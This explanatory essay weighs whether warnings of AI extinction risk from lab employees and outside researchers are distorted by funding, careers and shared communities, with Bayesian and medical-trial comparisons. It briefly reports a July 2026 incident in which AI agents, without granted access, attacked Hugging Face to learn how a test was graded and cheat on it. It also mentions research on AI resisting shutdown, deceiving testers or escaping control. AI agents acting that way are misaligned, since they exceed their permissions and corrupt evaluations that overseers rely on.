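Signing was easy at Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders signed the letter and the company endorsed it. The fivefold difference in signatures therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are five times as worried as Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories were not researchers, including a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Although their bosses supported the letter, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared abuse from strangers more than trouble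 at work.

The other 96% of staff at the three companies hadn't signed by that evening. The letter was very new, so this is almost no evidence of what they thought.

The signatories disagreed among themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that we must slow down in order to survive, while a colleague, Vie McCoy, supported the letter but was "not in favor of stopping". The letter doesn't mention extinction, and thezvi, who supports it, thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and helped attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained of "softpedaling". The L.A. Times later described the letter as urging a global slowdown, which is more than it asked for. The letter is good evidence that more than a thousand employees want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence about how many expect a catastrophe.

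### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, one of the July signatories, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over.

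He was less sweeping about the companies' conduct than the headlines suggested. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he called their safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, not fake. He also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, though he feared it would have to. The journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg complained in Fortune (2026) that he had revealed no specific wrongdoing. That is a fair criticism of him as a whistleblower, but it matters less here because his main claim was about what his colleagues believe.

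He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon added that executives and senior researchers often "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, public statements by company leaders understate their concern. Others at the companies supported parts of his account:

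- Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports.
- Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers.
- Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there think they are building something that could kill everyone.

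None of them offered numbers, and people with frightened friends may overestimate how common the fear is. Marks and Turner also worked on safety, where concern is highest. Coxon himself wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with a general belief among the people building AI that it could kill everyone this decade.

Later reporting also makes the companies look more divided. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some researchers wanted to halt all training of new models, while others were confident that people would always be able to control AI, however powerful it became. The claim about executives remains plausible but untested. A good test would be to survey senior staff anonymously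 and compare their answers with what the same group tells journalists.

The reply from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, is stronger evidence because he was describing his own opinion. He gave his estimate of more than 10% within ten years and confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. The Next Web calls him an executive, but he was speaking as a researcher, and his estimate is not a company forecast.

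His 10% figure is specific, but it is less clear whom he meant by "we". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who answered him, found the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" but didn't know what probability to give literal extinction. Wolfe therefore did not endorse the 10% figure, although Zeteo lists both men among nine experts warning that AI could kill us all very soon.

Coxon's warning was not the first, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes this wider reach to timing, including a public backlash against data centres, and notes that a belief can spread because people keep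 hearing it, whether or not it is true. The number of views is therefore no reason to trust Coxon more than Sharma.

### The interviews at frominside.ai

Later that month Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with current and former company researchers on the website frominside.ai. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave no number but said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave us "maybe all dead".

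According to a summary by the Czech technology site Smartmania, Palisade says that it approached interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. All of this makes high estimates more likely, so Nanda's 10% and Irving's 50% can't be taken as typical of their companies.

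Smartmania names Jeffrey Ladish as the only interviewee from Anthropic. He used to work on security there, but he also founded Palisade, the organisation that conducted the interviews.

The reasons researchers give in the interviews are more valuable than the numbers. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk, which is a coherent answer to the common question of why frightened people stay. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, addressed the suspicion that the warnings are marketing. In Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, she tells viewers they should certainly be wary of what she says, because the lab pays her.

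### Sceptics outside the companies

Outside sceptics give several reasons, and some of them would agree with Hubinger that present AI systems are badly controlled. Heidy Khlaaf objects partly to the method. She wants scientific claims to be open to disproof, and told Scripps News that without this, predictions of extinction resemble religious arguments. She also raised the practical objection that the computers that run nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that the engineering standards are far stricter than for ordinary software. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to get in on a USB drive.

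Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, so his doubts about an AI-designed plague deserve particular attention. After a virus is designed, making it requires the right ingredients in the right order at the right temperature, and one mistake can ruin it. If this were easy, he argued, drug design would be easy too. Instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but attacks are rare because governments police the materials. Xing wants lawmakers to demand a chain of physical evidence before they act.

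People who fear extinction have two replies. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, and points out that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. That answers part of Xing's case, since the AI wouldn't have to do the physical work itself, but the person would still face the same difficult chemistry and the same controls. Soares replies that a superintelligent AI would find methods that people can't imagine, so showing that the known routes are blocked proves little. His answer may be correct, but it is the kind of argument Khlaaf objects to, since no list of obstacles could count against it.

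Still, researchers can test parts of the argument by checking whether AI systems resist being switched off, deceive their testers or break out of secure environments, and the results could support either side.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most systematic case that AI will take decades to change the world in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that inventing a method is much quicker than getting organisations to use it well. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Slow adoption would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

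Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. They argue that a system's danger comes from its power to change its surroundings, which people can withhold however intelligent the system is. They expect that an AI would have to perform reliably on less important decisions before a company let it make important ones, and that dangerous behavior would show up at that earlier stage. They also think familiar computer security methods would help, such as giving a program only the access it needs. In an earlier essay, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" (2024), they argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk, because these estimates rest on neither comparable past cases nor an established theory.

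The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face poses a problem for the argument about power. According to an investigation described by Smartmania, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was graded and cheat on it. Nobody had given them the access they used. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that ordinary security failed, that better security can prevent such failures, and that the attack was very far from causing an extinction. Much of the disagreement is about whether such failures will stay small enough to learn from.

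Other academics doubt that AI can improve itself without limit. Sergiu Klainerman wrote *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) after AI had begun solving famous problems in his own field. He accepts that many of the proofs are correct, but he thinks the great advances in science came from new concepts, and he sees no evidence that AI can keep inventing those on its own. He compares self-improving AI to attempts to create life from simple chemicals, which have produced many of the parts but never a self-sustaining cell. The comparison is suggestive, but AI developers don't need a fully self-sustaining process. If AI merely helped human engineers work much faster, its capabilities could still advance faster than their safety measures.

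Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, told Scripps News that making a computer "spring to life" is seductive, and that people who have done it find it easy to imagine limitless progress. He also thinks few AI researchers know much about nuclear weapons. His account might explain why some people are worried, but it can't show that they are wrong. Appealing experiences could also sway sceptics, such as watching earlier predictions fail.

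### Sceptics with company jobs

Some people who work for AI companies don't fear what those companies build. Yann LeCun dismissed AI extinction scenarios while he was at Meta. He left at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

One of his reasons is that a clever machine needn't want to dominate. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that this drive came from evolution and isn't a natural result of intelligence. Many worried researchers accept this but still expect an AI to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. This is the idea of instrumental convergence that Field asked about. LeCun also thinks that today's language models don't understand the physical world and will never reach human-level intelligence by growing larger. His company is developing an alternative, so he now has a commercial stake in that opinion, though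 he held it long before.

Andrew Ng, who compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, led AI teams at Google and the Chinese company Baidu. These examples and the anonymous optimists in Wright's article show that the alarmed staff at frontier companies are only the most visible part of the industry.

### Careers that cross the line

Many of the best-known outsiders, on both sides, have been insiders:

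| Person | Company past | Later position | View of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | University of Toronto (emeritus) | Worried |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute, then the non-profit Resolution | Worried |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | AI Futures Project | Worried |
| Heidy Khlaaf | OpenAI | AI Now Institute | Sceptical |
| Sayash Kapoor | Facebook | Princeton University | Sceptical |

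Paul Christiano has worked in government and his main job is now outside the AI companies, but few people would call him independent of OpenAI. He leads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He supported Coxon's warning, and in November he put the chance of an AI takeover at around 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can.

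Researchers also move into AI companies. Leike, who left OpenAI in protest, now works at Anthropic. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan were professors at Berkeley when they worked on the Science article, and the July 2026 letter lists them as vice-presidents at Meta and Google. Treating the article as testimony from outsiders and the letter as testimony from insiders therefore counts some people twice.

People whose careers overlap also give less independent testimony. Irving and Nanda have both worked at Google DeepMind and belong to the same small field of safety research, so their warnings are not two independent findings. The same applies to sceptics who learned to distrust AI companies while working for them.

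People who never worked for a frontier company disagree about advanced AI too. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark are worried, while Narayanan, Bender and Klainerman are not. Even this group isn't completely separate from industry, since Bengio co-founded Element AI, a start-up that sold AI to businesses.

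## Who pays and employs researchers outside the companies

Researchers outside the AI companies can still depend on them for grants, computing power or their next job. Those who study advanced AI risk at non-profits depend more on a few philanthropists, and two of the main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Almost everyone in the field has ties of some kind, but the kinds of tie and the amounts of money differ greatly between groups.

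### Company money in university departments

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, counted the computer science professors who had taken money from large technology companies. They chose four leading departments, at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and looked up 267 professors. For each one they checked for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They also noted whether a company had paid for part of the professor's training, and whether the professor had ever worked for one, even as an intern or consultant. These are the results for the professors who had published enough information:

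| Professors | Had a company grant or award | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and training |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

More than four in ten professors (118) had published too little about their funding to be classified. If none of them had ever received a company grant, the share of professors with such grants would fall from 52% to 29%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 73%. The true share is probably below 52%, because one award listed on a website is enough to show that a professor has received a company grant, while showing that a professor never has requires a fairly complete CV.

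Professors who write about AI ethics were no more likely to have had a company grant than other AI professors. The 97% in the last column is 32 people out of 33, only three more than the 29 expected at the rate for AI professors in general.

The study also counts contacts with companies without measuring how much a researcher depends on them, so a summer internship twenty years ago has the same weight as a grant that pays for half a laboratory. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that elite universities attract unusual amounts of money, so the results may not hold for the average department. Their data end in April 2020, before Anthropic existed, and the ethics papers they looked for were about fairness and the effects of AI on society. The results are therefore much better evidence about the field that produced many critics of the extinction debate than about academics who fear extinction.

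Companies also pay for some of that field's meetings. Google sponsored the main conference on fairness in AI in all three years that Abdalla and Abdalla examined, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two. At the NeurIPS conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at one of the companies. The exception featured four heads of AI from big banks. Of 17 opinion articles on AI's social effects in Nature and Science, ten had at least one author with a financial tie.

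Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's support for health research. They don't claim that technology companies set out to influence anyone, but they think the money can change what academics study even if nobody intends it to.

### Hiring and computing power

Companies also hire many of the people whom universities train. In a 2023 article in Science, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced how far AI research had moved into industry:

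| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Share of the largest AI models built by industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on AI tests that involved industry | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) |

Companies had increased their hiring of AI professors eightfold since 2006. By 2021, their image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, and larger models need more computing power. Canada's national computing service could meet only a fifth of academics' demand for the chips used for AI.

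These figures cover industry in general, and most of the PhDs in the first row did not go to a frontier company. But if seven in ten of a professor's students will look for work at a company, the professor has a reason to stay on good terms with companies, even without taking a grant from one. Researchers who stay at universities are also a self-selected group. Many could have earned far more elsewhere, and some may have stayed partly because they distrust the companies.

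The gap has probably grown since. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the average PhD student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. O'Donovan and colleagues write that AI research was "becoming rapidly privatised" when they ran their survey in 2024.

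David Krueger, who co-wrote the Science article on extreme risks, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. He added that this is partly perception, since some company employees have little more access than academics do.

### Philanthropy for research on advanced AI risk

American government agencies have shown little interest in research on keeping advanced AI under human control, so most non-profits in this area rely on private donors. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of its money. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion to all its causes, including global health and farm animals. It reports that just over $200 million of this came from donors outside the couple's foundation.

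| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical AI safety, security and training) | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mostly AI) | – | $34 million | $20–40 million expected |
| Longview's public fund (AI and other catastrophic risks) | – | $1.5 million | – |

The first row comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Transformer gives a much lower figure for Coefficient, just over $205 million since January 2024, probably because it counted fewer kinds of grant or only those already published. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

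The second row's 2025 figure is from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities* reproduces the fund's estimate for 2026. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives the third row's total, which came from 2,171 people. Coefficient supplied about 91% of the money these three funders gave in 2025. Its share of the whole field's funding is lower because there are other donors, but a non-profit that Coefficient turns down has few other sources for a grant of similar size.

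In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, the new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. That grant is almost as large as Coefficient's total AI safety funding in 2024. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

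Funders can now approve grants very quickly. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the main investigator.

Coefficient is open about its views on AI. The head of its AI grantmaking writes that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world isn't ready for it. One of its teams plans specifically for the possibility that such AI will arrive within a few years.

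The Survival and Flourishing Fund works differently. Its 2025 money all came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but twelve outside evaluators studied the applications, and an algorithm combined their judgements with his. The grants included:

- $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project;
- $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute;
- $1.1 million for Palisade Research, which made the frominside.ai interviews;
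- $1.0 million for a technology and security centre at RAND;
- $170,000 for a laboratory at Cornell University and $101,000 for a research group at the University of Toronto.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the twelve evaluators. His group accounted for only $46,000 of his institute's $1.6 million, so most of the support came from people who judged separately. Still, the example shows how small this field is, since the people who know enough to judge the applications often work for the applicants.

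The same donors also pay for much of the research on what experts believe. They have supported the AI Impacts surveys and the eight-week debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, as well as Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, which measure or predict how fast AI is advancing. These organisations' findings come from different people but were often funded by the same donors.

Older foundations outside effective altruism have taken some interest in AI risks. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings where leading scientists from different countries discuss them (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, Packard Foundation). These grants are far smaller than Coefficient's.

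### The donors' stakes in AI companies

Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports. This removes the simplest financial motive, but if the non-profit sells its shares to pay for grants, a higher share price will give it more money to donate. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first investment round.

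Anthropic's founders and staff could soon become much larger donors. The company went public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price. Anthropic plans to put another 5% of the company's shares into a charitable fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027.

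Nobody knows how much of this will go to research on AI. The likely recipients include charities for global health and animal welfare, and a falling share price could shrink the total. But one per cent of the founders' promise would be $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Coefficient is already preparing for many new donors, and it is expanding now partly because organisations need time to grow large enough to use the money well.

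Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new wealth. When Smith asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, about its reputation as Anthropic's foundation, he answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said Coefficient also tries to cooperate with the OpenAI Foundation, which has hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on disease.

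So far, most of the money for outside research on advanced AI risk has come from fortunes made at Facebook and Skype. Within a few years, a large part could come from Anthropic shares. A researcher at a non-profit could then owe their salary to Anthropic's success without having any contact with the company.

### How the sums compare

Coefficient's billion dollars a year is a lot for a field that few academics took seriously ten years ago, but it is much less than the companies spend. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same period a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. These figures imply a total of about $18.8 billion, or $69 million a day, so a billion dollars would cover about two weeks. The bill includes serving customers as well as research, but no outside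 group could pay for experiments on that scale.

Public spending on AI is also small compared with industry's. According to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, nonmilitary US agencies spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021 and the European Commission planned to spend about $1.2 billion, while industry spent more than $340 billion worldwide. Coefficient's expected spending on AI safety in 2026 is about two-thirds of what those US agencies spent on all AI work in 2021. An outside researcher who wants to study loss of control may well have a better chance of getting money from a private foundation than from the government.

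### Forums, fellowships and a shared set of ideas

Money is only one of the things that connect people in this field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people who worry about advanced AI meet, learn from each other and find work. They examined four activities: building a community through online forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing safety research, and running competitions with cash prizes. They conclude that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study threats to human survival, now form a single "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of deciding what is true.

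They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student then takes a job at a technology company and helps to build language models. In this story the student is worried about AI before a company pays them, which fits the evidence that safety researchers mostly choose the field because they are already concerned. But the student also got ideas, friends and career advice from the same community that many of the outside experts come from.

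If a safety researcher at Anthropic and one at a non-profit learned the same arguments on the same forums, their views are no more independent than those of two former colleagues. This applies much less to the thousands of researchers who published at conferences and answered the AI Impacts surveys.

Donors helped the AI safety community grow. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe the effect of the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022. The fund supported organisations, research and media projects connected to effective altruism, and closed when his exchange went bankrupt later that year. They note that the community carried on without it.

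They set out to describe the community rather than measure it, so they can't tell us what share of worried researchers came through its forums and fellowships. They also chose not to study AI ethics researchers in the same depth, so we can't conclude from their study that people who fear extinction are more closely connected than people who don't. Transformer points out that academics in many fields marry each other and work in the same few places, but considers AI safety unusually closed, because so many of its researchers, funders and company contacts live in the San Francisco area or London, and because much of the work appears on forums without ordinary peer review.

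There is some evidence that funding affects what researchers study. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who work on language models, made a similar observation about colleagues who had taken up the subject. They wrote that students wanted supervisors and "Funders need grant recipients." Both examples concern the choice of research method and don't show that money changed anyone's opinion about extinction.

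### Safety researchers outside this community

Many people who work on AI safety have no connection with these forums or donors. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research and followed references from 11 influential papers. Of the 2,783 candidates they found, 383 met their criteria. They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about errors caused by noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled images, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI would let people correct it.

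Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than the debate about extinction and continues an older tradition of engineering. The first claim is clearly right, but their method understates the share of safety research that concerns advanced AI risk. They searched for words such as "robust", which brought in a lot of ordinary machine learning, and left out forums and most unreviewed papers, where researchers who worry about advanced AI often publish. The search also ended in November 2023.

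Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly corrected for this in a second study. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,397 of the safety papers from a list of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as universities, non-profits such as Redwood Research, and the UK's AI Security Institute. "The safety literature" therefore includes work by both company staff and outsiders.

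The two groups of papers shared some concerns, especially about transparency, reproducibility and weak regulation. Both authors, who argue for a wider view of safety, also served as evaluators in 2025 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's main donors. They worked on its fairness section, which accounted for $1.8 million of the $34 million.

### Grants, access and fellowships from the companies

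Companies fund some outside safety research directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with Tallinn and several foundations. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its size at just over $10 million. That is about 1% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, so the fund can't provide much of the income of non-profits in this area. Some companies also give outside researchers free credits for running their models.

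Access to models and internal records may matter more to researchers than a grant. Abdalla and Abdalla observed that critics can hardly study systems that companies protect as trade secrets without the companies' cooperation, and that this exposes even the most independent academic to a conflict of interest. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main organisations to analyse the attack. Redwood didn't need OpenAI's money, having received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, but it relied on OpenAI for access to the evidence.

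Fellowships let companies and non-profits recruit people early. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and gets much of its money from donors close to effective altruism. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. Anthropic also runs a fellowship. *80,000 Hours*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which compiles figures from elsewhere, puts the fellowship's pay at $2,100 a week and the share of fellows Anthropic later hires at more than 40%. If that is right, many people who count as outsiders during the fellowship are in effect being considered for jobs at Anthropic.

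### Movement of staff and the government institutes

People also leave the companies for non-profits, and donors encourage it. Coefficient believes many employees of frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched a programme, Project Tailwind, to find and fund founders. It also urges the groups it supports to raise salaries to compete for staff. If these efforts succeed, more outside researchers will be former company employees.

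METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, shows how closely these employers are linked. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and it has hired former Coefficient and Longview staff. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who later joined the US government's AI institute. Transformer reports that Christiano was married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient. It would therefore be misleading to treat METR, Coefficient and the US institute as three independent sources, though none of these links suggests that METR's measurements are wrong.

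Government institutes are a third possible employer, and in principle the most independent, since neither a company nor a donor pays the salaries. But Berger told Smith that the institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere have struggled to keep staff, and that experts at non-profits could one day move to the regulators. Irving went the other way, working at the UK's AI Security Institute before he started Resolution with Coefficient's $160 million.

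Company staff face a more direct constraint while employed. One former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who check papers and blog posts before publication, mostly for how they will look. He said researchers avoid projects they don't expect to be able to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Both accounts concern one company and come from people who have left it, but they suggest that what OpenAI's staff publish may understate their worries.

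| Group | Main income | Usual next jobs | Likely pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company staff | Salary and company shares | Rival companies, start-ups, non-profits | The share price, checks on publications, colleagues' opinions |
| University AI researchers | University salary, public grants, some company grants | Companies or permanent academic posts | Need for computing power and model access, students who want company jobs |
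| University researchers in AI ethics | Much the same, often with past company ties | Academic posts, non-profits, companies | Company sponsorship, and a reputation built on present harms |
| Non-profit researchers on advanced AI risk | Grants from a few donors, most of them worried about AI | Other non-profits, companies, government | Donors' beliefs, company permission for access, a close social circle |
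| Government institute staff | Public salary | Companies, non-profits, regulators | Political priorities, company cooperation, better pay elsewhere |

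## The argument that company warnings serve company interests

So many researchers have ties to AI companies or their backers that ignoring them all would leave few people to listen to. It is more useful to work out how much less weight a statement deserves when the speaker has a stake in it. That depends on how likely the speaker would be to say it even if it were false.

### Weighing what an interested person says

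Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a claim before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

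Suppose a company's warnings help it sell AI, and its staff would warn of a catastrophe with a probability of 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it weren't. Their warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real (odds of 1 to 9) should raise that estimate to about 12%. If the probability of a false warning were only 0.2, the ratio would be 3, and the listener should raise the estimate to 25%.

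If the staff would give the warning whatever the facts were, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10%. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't turn the warning into evidence that we are safe. People who conclude that a warning is false because the company profits from it are mistakenly treating it as evidence of safety.

A statement against interest is stronger evidence because few people will harm their own interests to say something they don't believe. Suppose employees would lose their jobs for warning the public. Fewer would speak whether or not the danger were real, perhaps 20% if it were and 2% if it weren't. A warning would then be 10 times as likely if the danger were real, so a listener who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to about 53%.

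The same reasoning applies to reassurance. At a company with a very strong motive to frighten people, staff might warn with a probability of 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it weren't. A warning would again multiply the odds of danger by only about 1.2, but an employee's statement that there was nothing to fear would multiply them by 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25. The same motive therefore can't be a reason to dismiss both warnings and reassurance from company staff. If AI companies profit from fear, reassurance is the stronger evidence, and if they profit from calm, warnings are.

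Counting speakers can also overstate the evidence. Ten independent warnings, each with a ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6, but warnings from ten people with the same employer and motive are much closer to one warning than to ten.

### What money does to medical research

Those probabilities are made up, but medicine has real measurements, because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them. In 2012 the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies comparing trials with and without industry funding. Industry-funded trials were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If half of independent trials were positive, about 66% of industry-funded trials would be. *How Basic Scientists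 Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* adds that industry-funded trials were also less likely to find harms. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

The industry trials did not have a higher risk of bias by the usual measures of quality. The 2012 review found that their conclusions went further than their data justified, which is one explanation for the gap. Drug companies may also prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case part of the gap would reflect real differences between the drugs.

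The effect of industry funding on results varies a great deal between subjects. Of eleven studies of industry funding in surgery, five found a link with positive results and six didn't. The link was much stronger in research on drinks. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications about milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

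The figure of 1.32 compares sponsors, so it isn't a likelihood ratio, which would compare drugs that work with drugs that don't. If sponsorship multiplied the chance of a positive result by 1.32 for good and bad drugs alike, 0.6 and 0.2 would become 0.79 and 0.26, and the ratio would still be 3. Sponsorship weakens the evidence only if it raises the chance by a larger factor for bad drugs than for good ones. We can't tell from the combined figure whether it does.

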